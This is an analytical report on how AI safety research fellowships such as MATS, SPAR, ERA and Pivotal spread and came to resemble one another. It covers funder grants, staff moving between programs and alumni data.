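| MATS founding and field-building track | New organisation or project | Yes |
| Horizon and Talos | Work for a policy host | Partly, since fellows disperse |
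| Tarbell | Journalism | Partly, since fellows work for news organisations |
| MATS Residency | Research reviewed in blocks | Only the intakes, reviews and support |

### Does the field train too many researchers?

In 2025, a former fellow of Non-Trivial, a selective program for people who haven't started university, argued that AI safety's training programs were too focused on research. The author had spent the six months after Non-Trivial applying unsuccessfully to a series of fellowships. After looking into the subject for about 30 hours, they counted more than 20 full-time fellowships, including only three for non-researchers, each of which accepted at most 2% of applicants.

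The author worried about how this filters people. Someone at the 94th percentile for research ability may fail to get into a research fellowship, yet be at the 99th percentile for government work or advocacy. Those who get in tend to stay in the field, and some later move into policy or management. Employers may then favour them over experienced managers because a fellowship looks like proof of commitment. People who can't see another way in may also keep applying for research programs when they would do better to contact other employers directly.

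Someone who had done a lot of hiring disagreed with part of this. They would rather hire a former researcher as a manager than someone with an MBA, because they could teach the researcher to manage people but could not teach the MBA graduate enough about the technical work to set priorities. A former civil servant who teaches mathematics had found the same. The original author replied that this had changed their mind.

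This is a good reason to choose technical people to manage technical teams, but a much weaker one for media work, fundraising or running events, where technical knowledge matters less. Another commenter suggested a more practical reason for the shortage of non-research programs. A beginner's weak research project mostly wastes a mentor's time, but careless operations work can damage the organisation that takes them on.

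Since 2025, fellowships have become more open to people who don't want to be researchers. MATS's founding track, GovAI's Applied Track and the Generator Residency all accept them. These options are still a small part of what is on offer, and founding and field-building is only one of seven tracks at MATS.

### Larger programs or new ones?

Tilman Räuker, who helped organise Pivotal's first fellowship, has argued that even a much larger MATS or Astra would not produce enough researchers. Some capable people can't relocate, don't want a full-time program or need more financial security. Others would never apply because they don't think such programs are for people like them. He suggested programs for narrower groups, including startup founders, open-source programmers, management consultants, quantitative traders, historians and competitive debaters, and programs in places far from the main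 centres.

Räuker also raised the most obvious objection, that nobody knows how many people the existing programs lose in this way. A historian who already worries about catastrophic risks from AI might well apply to a general fellowship. Some applicants also care more about a program's prestige than about whether it was designed for their profession. That favours expanding MATS, which already has the reputation, staff and mentors.

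Räuker answered that new programs attract people who trust the community and are willing to take a risk. Räuker thought, from experience in the first cohorts of Pivotal and ARENA, a technical bootcamp, that this might loosely correlate with later success, and invited others to check the data. But early participants also entered a much smaller field, with less competition for jobs and unsolved problems, so their success may have had little to do with the programs being new.

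One reader pointed out that although a wider variety of programs would attract a wider variety of people, it doesn't follow that the field should put its effort into new programs instead of existing ones. To show that, Räuker would need to compare what each option costs and how many useful researchers it adds. Räuker accepted that expanding existing programs was part of the answer, and MATS is doing both, with a third cohort each year as well as its new tracks.

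Another objection applies to both a larger MATS and a fellowship for historians. If the field can't pay for more jobs, people will finish their training, fail to find work in AI safety, and then lose their skills or leave.

Money may not be the problem. MATS launched its founding track because it believed that funding was growing faster than organisations could use it. Some of the hiring managers it interviewed in late 2025 said they had money for junior staff but too few senior people to supervise them. If MATS and these managers are right, the most useful new programs would produce managers and founders, whose organisations could employ the researchers that other fellowships train. But new research organisations also need experienced supervisors, and at first they would probably have to hire them from organisations that are already short of them.

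## How far did funders drive the spread?

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has funded many of the nonprofit programs compared here. It gives away money mainly on behalf of Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It has supported SERI, MATS, ERA, Pivotal, LASR Labs and Kairos, which runs SPAR. Perhaps these programs look alike because their organisers all had to satisfy the same few grantmakers.

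A funder could spread the MATS model by writing conditions into its grants, by choosing applicants whose plans it likes, or by signalling to would-be founders that it funds a certain kind of program. If signalling had an effect, programs of that kind should have started after the funder announced its interest. The effect of choosing among applicants is harder to detect, because rejected applicants rarely publish their proposals.

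### The grants in order

Open Philanthropy funded the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) before MATS existed. It gave SERI $1.5 million over two years for student education, including fellowships. This followed a grant in December 2019, half a year before SERI's first summer internship, according to Longterm Wiki's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative — Global Catastrophic Risk Education*, a copy of the funder's record. In March 2021 Open Philanthropy added $210,000 for stipends at that summer's internship.

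Open Philanthropy made the first MATS grant in November 2021, giving $195,000 for a two-month program of research under a mentor. The following April, it gave about $1 million for the second cohort, held that summer. For the third, in the winter of 2022–23, it gave $1,538,000 to AI Safety Support, which paid fellows' stipends. It gave another $2,047,268 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that handled money for MATS until MATS incorporated, according to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars* (2022). Together, the two grants come to about $62,000 for each of the 58 fellows, compared with $33,000 for each of the 31 fellows in the second cohort. Open Philanthropy separately gave Conjecture $457,380 for the London extension.

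SERI's older, general fellowship cost much less. It received $400,000 for the summer of 2022, or about $12,000 for each of its 33 participants, most of whom worked remotely, according to Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowships (2022)* (2022). Open Philanthropy funded both of SERI's programs that summer and later paid to expand the specialised one, even though it was more expensive.

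Grants to the European programs were smaller. Longterm Wiki's *Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative — Summer Research Program* lists $509,543 for CERI in March 2022, and EA Forum's *Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative* reports that it had received nearly $750,000 by that July. EA Forum's *Existential Risk Alliance* (2023) gives a later figure of $1.75 million, which seems to include CERI's money. That would leave about $1 million for ERA itself by the end of 2023. Open Philanthropy also gave CHERI $286,500 in May 2023, and its grants to the program grew after CHERI became Pivotal. Good Ventures' *Pivotal Research — Summer Research Fellowship (2024)* (2024) and Good Ventures' *Pivotal Research — Research Fellowships* (2024) list two awards in 2024, the second nearly three times the size of CHERI's.

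| Award date | Program | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | SERI summer fellowship | $210,000 |
| November 2021 | MATS, first program | $195,000 |
| March 2022 | CERI summer fellowship | $509,543 |
| April 2022 | MATS, second cohort | $1,008,127 |
| June 2022 | SERI summer fellowship | $400,000 |
| November 2022 | MATS, third cohort | $3,585,268 |
| May 2023 | CHERI summer fellowship | $286,500 |
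| May 2023 | University of Chicago summer fellowship | $285,000 |
| June 2023 | MATS, fourth cohort | $1,240,840, plus a separate grant to BERI |
| November 2023 | MATS | $2,641,368 |
| January 2024 | ERA | $1,015,101, later revised to $767,585 |
| March 2024 | Pivotal | $395,608 |
| May and June 2024 | MATS, two cohorts | $5,763,638 |
| November 2024 | Pivotal | $836,507 |
| May 2025 | University of Chicago summer fellowship | $380,800 |
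| 2026 | Kairos, including SPAR | $50 million over two years |

LASR Labs received £230,010, according to Open Philanthropy's *LASR Labs Fellowship Program*. It also received part of a £1,256,600 grant to Arcadia Impact, which covered an office and student groups in London too (*Arcadia Impact EA and AI Group Support in London*). Grants like these are probably why LASR can now offer the stipend that AI Safety Hub could not afford, so at least that part of the template depended on a funder.

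MATS lists several donors but depends mostly on Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures supplied about $20 million, or 96%, of the $20.9 million in cash that MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists for 2025. The true share could be higher, because another $450,000 came from BERI, which had earlier received Open Philanthropy's grants for MATS. Other funders gave too little to keep MATS at its present size. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $289,000 and the Cooperative AI Foundation $68,294 in 2025, and Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, gave $584,000 in 2024.

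### Which came first, the program or the grant?

At Stanford, SERI had the funder's financial support before it ran a summer internship, and MATS grew out of SERI. Without that support, MATS might have started much later or not at all.

The MATS trial and its first grant came within weeks of each other, and the organisers may well have known before they began that the money was coming.

Judging by the dates, the European programs started without Open Philanthropy. CERI welcomed its first fellows eight months before its March 2022 grant, and CHERI had run two summer programs before its May 2023 grant. SPAR began in 2023, and Kairos, which later took it over, didn't exist until mid-2024. In these cases Open Philanthropy funded the growth of programs that others had already started.

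CHERI needed a smaller funder to get started. The Long-Term Future Fund paid $34,064 for CHERI's first six-week program and gave SERI $60,000 in the same round. The Swiss organisers seem to have been fairly free to decide how to use the money. The grant was for students from Switzerland, but a reader commenting on the fund's report (Long-Term Future Fund, 2021) believed that CHERI had accepted applicants from elsewhere in Europe, including Britain.

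The two funders were not entirely independent. Asya Bergal chaired the Long-Term Future Fund that spring, and by July she was also writing Open Philanthropy's call for proposals. Claire Zabel, who co-wrote the call, had investigated Open Philanthropy's grants to SERI. A handful of people therefore judged several of these programs when they were new, and their tastes could have mattered even when the money came from different funders.

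### What the calls for proposals require

*Open Philanthropy is seeking proposals for outreach projects* (Asya Bergal and Claire Zabel, 2021) invited people to start or expand projects that would draw others into work on the long-term future. Open Philanthropy wanted programs that engaged promising people aged 15 to 25, covered subjects such as global catastrophic risks, and let participants meet people already working on those risks. The last criterion came closest to a request for mentors, but a weekend with guest speakers would have met it. The examples included the summer research programs at SERI and FHI and a debating championship.

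Eli Rose and Bergal wrote the call that has since replaced it, Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*. The new call is open to fellowships, internships, residencies, courses and bootcamps, among other things. It lists MATS as an example of past funding, alongside BlueDot's online courses and ML4Good's bootcamps. Its hypothetical examples include a summer research fellowship, a two-week bootcamp and an online course for software engineers. The call sets no length, stipend or method of matching fellows with mentors.

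One rule in Coefficient Giving's call could favour fellowships. The money is for building up the field, so Coefficient Giving is unlikely to fund an academic lab's general research through the call, but it may pay for a mentorship program at the same lab. A researcher who wants more people working on a problem therefore has some reason to propose a fellowship. This might help explain why there are so many fellowships, though not why they last ten weeks or end with a symposium.

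Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, a separate call that closed in January 2026, was equally flexible about format. Training programs needed either a solid track record or a compelling case that they would help reduce catastrophic risks from AI. A first grant was typically $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, and the funder would then consider renewing it based on the results.

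That timetable suits short cohorts. A program with three-month fellowships can report what its fellows wrote and where they went before its first grant runs out, while a three-year program would have little to report by then. The early MATS grants worked in a similar way, with new money for each cohort. But MATS had planned its two-month research phase before any published grant for it, so the funder may simply have timed its payments to fit MATS's schedule. By 2024 the funder was paying for two cohorts at once, as Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) and *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) show, and MATS's main phase got longer.

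Open Philanthropy did not insist on short programs. In October 2024 it paid $709,567 for up to ten mentors and fellows to continue their research after the main MATS program, according to Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension* (2024).

There is better evidence that grants affected what fellows studied. ERA's 2023 cohort still included people working on climate and nuclear risks. Good Ventures' *Existential Risk Alliance* (2024) records that Open Philanthropy awarded ERA about $1 million in January 2024 for a fellowship on risks from advanced AI. Two months later ERA announced the "ERA:AI Fellowship". Open Philanthropy may have been willing to fund AI work but not climate or nuclear work, or the organisers may have decided to specialise and then applied for money to do so. The order of events fits both explanations equally well.

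Open Philanthropy may have pushed ERA to narrow its subject, but it did not push every fellowship to do so. Two months after the ERA award, it supported Pivotal's fellowship on global catastrophic risks of all kinds. In 2025 it funded the University of Chicago's fellowship through the AI call even though students there could work on AI "and other existential risk areas", according to Good Ventures' *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2025)* (2025).

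Private grant agreements could contain conditions that the public descriptions omit. But the programs this funder supports vary so much in length and in how they match fellows with mentors that the agreements seem unlikely to set a common rule on either.

### Did the funder choose programs that looked like MATS?

A funder can make a field more uniform without setting rules, by giving more to some programs than to others. AI Safety Camp, which runs part-time, remote teams, may have lost out in this way. An evaluator who studied the field's training programs in 2026 estimated the camp's annual budget at $60,000 to $300,000 and found that it had never received a grant from a major funder. Ryan Kidd also believed that the camp's fundraising had largely failed. By then MATS was receiving more in a month than the camp spent in a year.

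It is hard to blame the camp's part-time, remote format, because SPAR is also part-time and remote, and it belongs to Kairos, which has just received one of the funder's largest commitments to AI safety field-building. Open Philanthropy had already given Kairos $886,285 in October 2024, mainly to support university groups, according to Longterm Wiki's *Kairos Project — AI Safety University Group Support*. Oliver Habryka's earlier doubts about the camp were not about remote work either.

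Open Philanthropy's money shaped how large each program became. By the end of 2024, Open Philanthropy had given at least $16 million for MATS and far less to any European program. This funding made MATS the most visible example for anyone who wanted to start a fellowship, so the funder may have encouraged imitation without asking for it.

The funder's working methods also help programs it already knows. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from May 2026, describes a team with more money than staff time. The team gives special attention to renewing grants to its best performers and helping them expand. Grantmakers can presumably assess a renewal, or a new version of something familiar, faster than an untried design, which matters when their time is limited. In the comments, the writer Scott Alexander named MATS as one of five organisations that could usefully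 absorb another $10 million, and asked why money was going unspent while such options existed. One of the funder's staff replied that organisations may want other donors, may have received a grant too recently for another review, or may be waiting in the queue.

Outsiders mostly don't know what Coefficient Giving values in MATS. Kidd has said that the funder carried out several "highly detailed" investigations of the program's impact, all unpublished, and expects that it did the same for other large grantees. Some people who discussed this with Kidd wanted the funder to publish its analyses, at least for grants above $10 million. One pointed out that choosing the best available grant is different from measuring what would have happened without the program.

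The secrecy also matters for copying. If a published review had concluded, for example, that the research managers were worth their cost and the symposium was not, other organisers could have copied selectively. Without such a review, an organiser who wants to look fundable has reason to copy the whole program. Nobody has described doing this, but it would be a rational response to a funder that praises a program without publishing its reasons.

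Funders also have some influence over whom fellows can work with. The MATS budget has depended partly on funders' opinion of its mentors, and Coefficient Giving staff serve as mentors at Astra.

### When the funder reshapes a plan

Grantmakers can change proposals as well as accept or reject them. According to the same recruitment post, proposals often receive "some creative steering and reshaping by the investigator". An organiser who revised a plan with a grantmaker might not mention this when announcing the program, and the call for proposals wouldn't show it either.

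Kairos has been unusually open about its funders' influence. When it announced its $50 million, Kairos (2026) thanked Coefficient Giving, and Bergal in particular, for pushing it to be ambitious and for "substantially shaping the strategy" behind its new plans. Those plans bring SPAR closer to MATS in one respect. SPAR used to keep its costs per participant very low, but it now intends to spend more on items such as computing and to hire research managers to support newer and less experienced mentors.

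This is the best evidence so far that a funder helped to spread a feature of the template. But Kairos doesn't say who suggested the research managers, and it had its own good reasons to want them. SPAR had 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months before, and expected to accept well over 500 people. A program that large has to take on more mentors who lack experience, and they need help. Whoever suggested the research managers, the funder's money made them affordable.

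One reader of the announcement warned Kairos that it might be spreading itself thin by entering so many new areas at once, and another warned about growing too quickly and losing control of the organisation. If a funder urges all its grantees to grow at the same time, they could all overexpand together.

The funder now gives that kind of encouragement widely. It often asks its strongest grantees how they could spend more, including on computing and competitive salaries. Its commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expected them to exceed $1 billion in 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

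This may partly explain why stipends and compute budgets have risen so sharply. The post appeared in September 2026, after MATS had already advertised its higher rates for winter 2027, but it described changes the funder had been making for a year and a half. It concerned grantees in general and didn't mention fellows' stipends. Competition among the programs could have produced the increases, but only if the programs had enough money to raise their stipends and budgets.

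### An invitation to founders

In 2021 Open Philanthropy issued a funding call that encouraged people to start programs of this kind. It named the SERI and FHI research programs among its examples and wrote that there was "room for many more such programs". About a year later it had received 93 applications and given out more than $5 million through the call. Those grants covered many kinds of outreach, so only some of the money went to fellowships.

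The invitation came too late to explain the first European programs. Bergal and Zabel published it on 16 July 2021, three months after Nandini Shiralkar founded CERI and in the same month its fellows arrived. CHERI had received its first grant that spring. But CERI's larger grant in March 2022 did come through the invitation, which helped the existing program continue and grow.

The call more plausibly helped bring about the University of Chicago's summer fellowship for undergraduates and graduate students. The fellowship had the funder's support in June 2022, eleven months after the invitation, and received a further $285,000 in 2023, according to Longterm Wiki's *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2023)*. The dates fit, but its organisers could just as easily have been following the example of Stanford and Cambridge. It was originally called the Chicago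 School of Existential Risk and, like those programs, covered several threats, so SERI is a more likely model for it than MATS.

In 2025 an Open Philanthropy grantmaker argued much more strongly for these programs. After two years in the job, the grantmaker had been surprised by the returns on training people for AI safety. Organisations were competing for the few people who could be useful immediately, while many able people lacked the training, contacts or background knowledge to join them. A three-month fellowship could close much of that gap for the cost of three months' pay. The grantmaker also considered training a fairly safe investment when nobody knew which research would matter most, and the people trained could go on to train others.

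The post was partly meant to recruit founders. It urged experienced people between projects to consider starting a training organisation, and suggested a fellowship for mid-career technologists moving into policy, seminars for economists and a program for cybersecurity professionals. Anyone interested could apply to the funder's open call.

The argument is reasonable, but the post gave no estimate of what a placement costs or how many fellows would have found the same jobs anyway. Its chart showed applications growing, which is evidence that people want to enter the field but not that fellowships make them more useful. The author had also started out through a similar program. One commenter objected that the returns could be negative if the people trained went to work for AI companies such as Anthropic. Another asked whether thousands of unsuccessful applications were a good use of the applicants'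 time.

The post hardly needed to be rigorous to serve as a signal to founders, though. A person deciding whether to spend a year building a fellowship wants to know whether somebody will pay for it, and in the post a grantmaker offered encouragement and linked to the application form. However, the evidence doesn't include an account from a founder who started a fellowship because of such a message.

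More recently, Coefficient Giving has been looking for other kinds of projects. In December 2025 the head of its AI governance team explained how it scopes a project it thinks should exist, finds a founder and persuades that person to take the money. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* lists gaps including better incident reporting and tools for verifying treaties, but no fellowships. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched a public call for founders of ambitious AI safety initiatives, with talent scouts and a reward for successful referrals (*Project Tailwind*).

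Its grantees have moved in the same direction. MATS opened its founding and field-building track, and Kairos is planning an incubator for early 2027. Applications for the MATS track closed in June, three months before Project Tailwind began, so that call can't have prompted the track, though earlier conversations with the funder could have. Kairos dates its change of strategy to February 2026 and gives several reasons, including a growing shortage of generalists and "a higher availability of funding". The money made it practical for several organisations to respond within a few months of one another, whoever noticed the shortage first.

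### Fellowships that AI companies pay for

Anthropic pays for its own fellowship but has kept the template's cohort, mentor, stipend and research project. OpenAI has also chosen a fellowship. The basic format evidently appeals to organisations that don't need philanthropic grants, so grants may not be what keeps programs similar.

Anthropic pays fellows more than MATS does and keeps them longer, which suits an employer looking for recruits. But its researchers were already mentoring at MATS when its own program began, so the program shows that the format can survive without philanthropy, not that it would have developed without it. A company program that had developed the same design before 2021, with no contact with Stanford or Oxford, would be much stronger evidence.

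The companies also subsidise the philanthropic programs, but the subsidies recorded in the accounts are small. MATS valued its compute credits and subscriptions at $35,000 from Anthropic in 2024, $100,000 from Google in 2025 and $120,000 from OpenAI in 2026. MATS doesn't pay its mentors. Many of them work for these companies, and their time is probably worth more than the credits and subscriptions. A funder can pay for more places, but MATS can fill them only if enough mentors want to take on another fellow.

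## How far did organisers copy one another?

Organisers can also borrow from one another without a funder's encouragement. SPAR's founders said openly that they had done so, though from a program other than MATS.

SPAR began in spring 2023 as a project of the Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students (BASIS). Its organisers wrote in *Supervised Program for Alignment Research* (2023) that similar programs at Stanford AI Alignment and OxAI Safety Hub had inspired theirs. They thanked Gabe Mukobi and Aaron Scher for sharing materials from the Stanford group's Supervised Program in Alignment Research, and said they had drawn heavily on these, "not least the program name". Students at Stanford and Georgia Tech helped organise the next round.

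This is direct imitation of peers. Professional norms can spread without it, through people who take the same ideas from one program to the next.

BASIS knew about MATS, but mentioned it mainly to explain how SPAR would differ. MATS had a very high bar for mentors, most of whom were established researchers. BASIS thought that graduate students and some MATS fellows could supervise teams of undergraduates well. Although a student group supplied much of SPAR's design, four of the twelve supervisors BASIS listed for the first round had a MATS affiliation, including Marius Hobbhahn, who went on to lead Apollo Research. The following year, SPAR (2024) invited former MATS, Astra and GovAI fellows to apply as mentors.

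One feature of SPAR could have come from MATS. BASIS let mentors decide how many students to take, how to interview them and how selective to be. It hoped this freedom would attract more senior researchers, so it could also have had the idea independently. In other respects SPAR was closer to AI Safety Camp, and one reader asked what the main difference was.

### Was there room for a second MATS?

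While MATS was still part of SERI, one advocate of new projects wanted more programs to "compete" with it. Another person replied that when they asked a MATS organiser about starting a version at MIT, the organiser said only one of the two could survive, because only about 15 people were capable of this kind of mentoring.

The advocate answered that new programs could try formats that needed less of a mentor's time, or recruit researchers with moderate experience as mentors, just as graduate students often supervise undergraduates. They could also serve different people, as PIBBSS did. The advocate was less sure about the benefits of competition itself, but worried that people would see an existing program and conclude that they shouldn't try anything similar.

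The organiser's estimate looks too low in hindsight, since MATS alone had 57 mentors in the summer of 2025, but it may have been about right at the time. A belief that mentors were this scarce would have discouraged anyone from building a close copy. SPAR avoided the shortage by using less experienced mentors, which was one of the advocate's suggestions.

Some organisers have rejected parts of the MATS approach. An AI Safety Camp organiser argued that prestige is easy to game and said the camp doesn't pursue it. The organiser liked the camp's unimpressive name because it put off applicants looking for admiration. Sydney AI Safety offers a ten-week fellowship but tells applicants that other programs mainly try to accelerate their careers, while it treats this as a secondary aim.

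These statements show that organisers compare their programs with others, but they are poor evidence of how much anyone copied. A program advertising for applicants needs to explain why they should choose it over a better-known one, and has little reason to mention that it got its application process or its research managers from that competitor.

### Staff who moved between programs

Staff biographies are more informative, because people list their previous jobs whether or not they took ideas from them. Constellation has hired people from most of the programs that resemble MATS, and says a single team there supports the Astra Fellowship, the Anthropic Fellows Program and the OpenAI Fellowship.

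| Person | Earlier roles | Later role |
|---|---|---|
| Henry Sleight | Led the MATS program in London; Astra fellow | Managed the Anthropic Fellows Program at Constellation |
| Aris Richardson | Program work at MATS and BASIS; research at GovAI and ERA's parent organisation | Research program manager at Constellation |
| Morgan Simpson | Summer fellow at SERI and GovAI; research manager at ERA and Pivotal | Leads research management at Constellation |
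| Olivia Benoit | Program director at ERA | Supports founders and growing teams at Constellation |
| Tilman Räuker | Research manager at ERA | Co-director of Pivotal |

The same Constellation staff support Astra and the Anthropic and OpenAI fellowships, which both use a format much like Astra's. OpenAI scheduled its fellowship from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, almost the same months as Astra, and offered its fellows desks at Constellation alongside the other fellows. The similarity is therefore weak evidence that the format appeals to very different organisations, and the three programs are better treated as one case than as three separate decisions to adopt it.

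When Anthropic announced its fellowship, it explained the program by pointing to its experience with outside researchers. It said it had completed about a dozen projects with them in the past year, many of them published at top venues. Anthropic's researchers regularly mentored at MATS, so some of these may have been MATS projects, and the mentors would have known firsthand how MATS worked.

Former MATS employees also took that knowledge to other organisations. In a fundraising post, Kidd wrote that former team members had refounded Astra and gone on to manage Anthropic's external partnerships in AI safety. Kidd didn't name them and was presenting their careers as achievements of MATS, but the staff biographies broadly support this account.

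Sleight's career is the best-documented route from MATS to another program. Sleight writes in *Hi, I'm Henry!* that he led a 30-person research program for MATS in London before managing the Anthropic Fellows Program, where he supervised more than 15 projects at once. He worked closely with the MATS mentors at Anthropic and co-wrote the MATS report on the switch to research managers, a role MATS had first tried in London. He would have known the role well when he began managing Anthropic's fellows, though it isn't clear how much of that program he designed.

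Simpson came to Constellation by a different route. He leads the design of research management across the programs that Constellation supports, and previously did the job at ERA and Pivotal. ERA had research managers before MATS introduced them for every fellow. If Constellation's version draws on his experience there, part of what looks like the MATS model came to Berkeley from Cambridge and London.

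People have also moved into MATS. According to MATS, its research managers include a former GovAI fellow, a former SPAR mentor and someone who managed research projects at AI Safety Camp. Another did research in two MATS cohorts and founded Athena, a mentorship program for women in AI safety. Many of their colleagues came from employers outside the field, including Google, Boston Consulting Group and the US State Department, so some of the shared ideas may have started outside AI safety.

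MATS also inherited much from earlier programs through its staff. *Viktor Warlop, Oliver Zhang*, a funder's profile of two early MATS organisers, reports that both had worked on several SERI projects, including hackathons and summer research programs. MATS is a descendant of those summer programs by the same standard that makes Astra a partial descendant of MATS.

### Ryan Kidd's many roles

Kidd connects more of these organisations than anyone else whose roles are public. Kidd runs MATS, co-founded the LISA office in London and sits on its board, and advises Pivotal, BASE, AI Safety ANZ in Australia and New Zealand, and Catalyze Impact, which helps people start AI safety organisations. Kidd is also a "regrantor" on Manifund, a funding platform that gives selected people a budget to distribute as they see fit.

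Kidd's grants include $25,000 for PIBBSS, the full cost of a part-time Australian version of the ARENA bootcamp, and $5,000 to keep an AI safety office in Sydney open for two months. None of these grants paid for a copy of MATS, though Kidd, as both an adviser and a funder, could easily spread a favourite format that way.

In explaining the grant, Kidd instead encouraged PIBBSS to "embrace the weird" and said it would be a mistake to move towards more mainstream interpretability research. Kidd thought MATS was far from ideal for training "Connectors", researchers who link theory to experiments and sometimes open up new lines of research, because they need one to two years to develop and MATS then lasted ten weeks, with an optional four-month extension. MATS also chose fellows to suit established mentors rather than for their original ideas.

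This is good evidence that Kidd didn't want every program to look like MATS. It is weaker evidence about informal influence, because a new organiser who asks Kidd for advice will presumably hear a lot about how MATS does things. Kidd listed experience in selecting applicants as something an adviser from MATS could bring when he recommended a grant to Catalyze Impact.

The Catalyze grant also shows how closely these roles overlap. Kidd gave $15,000, enough for three months, and published a statement of conflicts of interest on Manifund. Kidd was an unpaid adviser to Catalyze, and Kay Kozaronek, a member of its team, had been a MATS fellow. Many of Catalyze's future participants would probably be MATS alumni, and funders might judge MATS by what those alumni achieved. Catalyze also wanted to hold its program at LISA. Kidd received no income from LISA but wanted it to succeed.

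Publishing all this was good practice, and these ties can be traced only because of it, but it doesn't make the judgement independent. Kidd acknowledged this when funding a different project, an evaluation of AI safety organisations, and asked the evaluator to publish the key results so that others could check them.

MATS also has ties through a board member who co-founded IAPS, which runs its own fellowship, and now directs the AI program at Longview Philanthropy, a funder.

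### What did sharing an office change?

Organisers who work at LISA can learn about other programs by talking over lunch. The office first housed the MATS extension phase, ARENA and BlueDot Impact, and LASR Labs now lists Pivotal, IAPS and Tarbell among the organisations whose people work there. LISA planned to use its team's experience of selecting MATS mentors and fellows when choosing its members. Sleight and Callum McDougall sat on its advisory board, and McDougall has also supervised LASR participants.

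LASR has taken some of its standards from the same circle. To explain what it means by research ability, it refers applicants to a guide by Ethan Perez, who has mentored for both MATS and Astra. An applicant preparing for LASR will therefore learn to value much the same skills as one preparing for Perez's stream at MATS. DiMaggio and Powell described this kind of influence when they wrote about professional norms, which can lead two programs to look for the same qualities in a researcher even if they organise their cohorts differently.

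LASR and MATS haven't converged on the same format. LASR still puts people in teams and has kept its longer schedule. Pivotal, in the same building, runs nine-week cohorts of individual fellows. These differences suggest that sharing an office hasn't led the organisers to copy whole programs.

After moving to London, Pivotal changed one important feature: it began asking applicants to choose a mentor first. Räuker can't have brought this rule from ERA, which still finds mentors after admission. Pivotal had said earlier, when it announced the move, that its former director, Naomi Nederlof, was becoming an adviser, and its new leaders may have been more willing to change things.

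Pivotal's decision to let mentors choose their participants is probably the strongest evidence that an organiser copied MATS directly, but SPAR had been doing the same since 2023. Pivotal could have taken the idea from either program, or adopted it only for the reason it gave, that mentors can define better projects.

### Where fellows go next

Fellows also carry experience from one program to another. For *Where do AI safety fellows go*, Christopher Clay manually collected the LinkedIn profiles of more than 600 current and former fellows from nine "late-stage" fellowships. Clay used this term for programs that he thought could lead directly to a job. He then recorded whether each person had done another fellowship, either one of the nine or a different program such as SPAR.

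| Fellowship | Did another one before | Did another one after | Either | Profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS | 4 (33%) | 0 | 4 (33%) | 12 |
| Talos | 11 (18%) | 12 (19%) | 20 (32%) | 62 |
| ERA | 8 (10%) | 17 (20%) | 25 (30%) | 84 |
| PIBBSS | 5 (16%) | 3 (10%) | 8 (26%) | 31 |
| Pivotal | 8 (12%) | 10 (15%) | 17 (25%) | 67 |
| Apart Labs | 6 (12%) | 9 (17%) | 11 (21%) | 52 |
| MATS | 33 (15%) | 15 (7%) | 45 (21%) | 218 |
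| GovAI | 15 (13%) | 12 (10%) | 24 (20%) | 118 |
| Tarbell | 1 (5%) | 0 | 1 (5%) | 21 |
| **Total, as Clay gives it** | **80 (12%)** | **72 (11%)** | **139 (21%)** | **647** |

Clay reports that 21.5% had done another fellowship. The "before" and "after" groups total 152, so at least 13 of the 139 had done one both before and after. Clay was surprised that so few had done a fellowship beforehand, and concluded that these programs mostly recruit from outside the usual series of fellowships.

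ERA fellows were twice as likely to do another fellowship afterwards as to have done one before, so Clay called ERA a feeder for other programs. The reverse was true of MATS, whose fellows were about twice as likely to have done one before as after. Clay attributes this to MATS's prestige, and it makes sense that people would try for the best-known program last.

Thirteen people moved directly between MATS and SPAR, and 13 between GovAI and ERA, the most for any pair of programs. MATS had nine such moves with AI Safety Camp, seven with ARENA, six with ERA and four with Talos. GovAI had nine with IAPS, seven with Talos and four with Pivotal. Apart Labs and SPAR had five. Technical researchers seem to move mostly to or from MATS, and governance researchers to or from GovAI.

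Some of the numbers are inconsistent. The rows add up to 665 profiles instead of 647, perhaps because some people appear under two fellowships. Clay also counts nine links between GovAI and IAPS, although only four of the twelve IAPS alumni in the table did another fellowship. The two counts may follow different rules, so small differences between link counts may not mean much.

Clay acknowledged other limitations. The data cover only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, by Clay's estimate between a third and a half of all alumni. People are less likely to list the less competitive programs, so the data probably undercount links with those programs. The choice of fellowships was somewhat arbitrary, and the nine vary a lot in size and in the experience they expect. Talos and Tarbell focus on placements, while most of the others focus on research.

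One reader noted that MATS claimed 446 alumni at the time, about twice as many as Clay had found. The reader suspected that the missing alumni were disproportionately people who had left AI safety or had become senior enough to remove MATS from their profiles. Either would make the sample unrepresentative. Clay's preliminary estimate that about 80% of alumni still work in AI safety is even less certain, because it relied on AI tools to extract the data and on subjective judgements about which jobs counted.

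The main limitation of Clay's work as evidence of copying is that it tracked fellows, who don't design the programs they attend. They may tell staff at their second program what the first did better, and a few later become staff themselves. Simpson, for example, was a fellow at SERI and GovAI before managing fellows elsewhere. But many fellows would move between programs even if the organisers had never spoken to one another, because the programs recruit similar people.

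The links also don't match the similarities between programs very well. MATS has its strongest link with SPAR, which is part-time, remote and doesn't pay a stipend. Pivotal now admits people much as MATS does, but the link between Pivotal and MATS isn't among Clay's ten strongest. If the model had spread mainly through fellows, the programs that exchange the most people would probably look the most alike.

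### Imitation or professional norms?

An organiser who wanted to imitate MATS had plenty of material to work from. In its report on the winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS even explained that it had cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour after feedback from alumni. ERA published a series of posts about its program, including one on hiring and one on how it expected to have an impact. To help people planning similar programs, BASIS described what had gone wrong in SPAR's first round.

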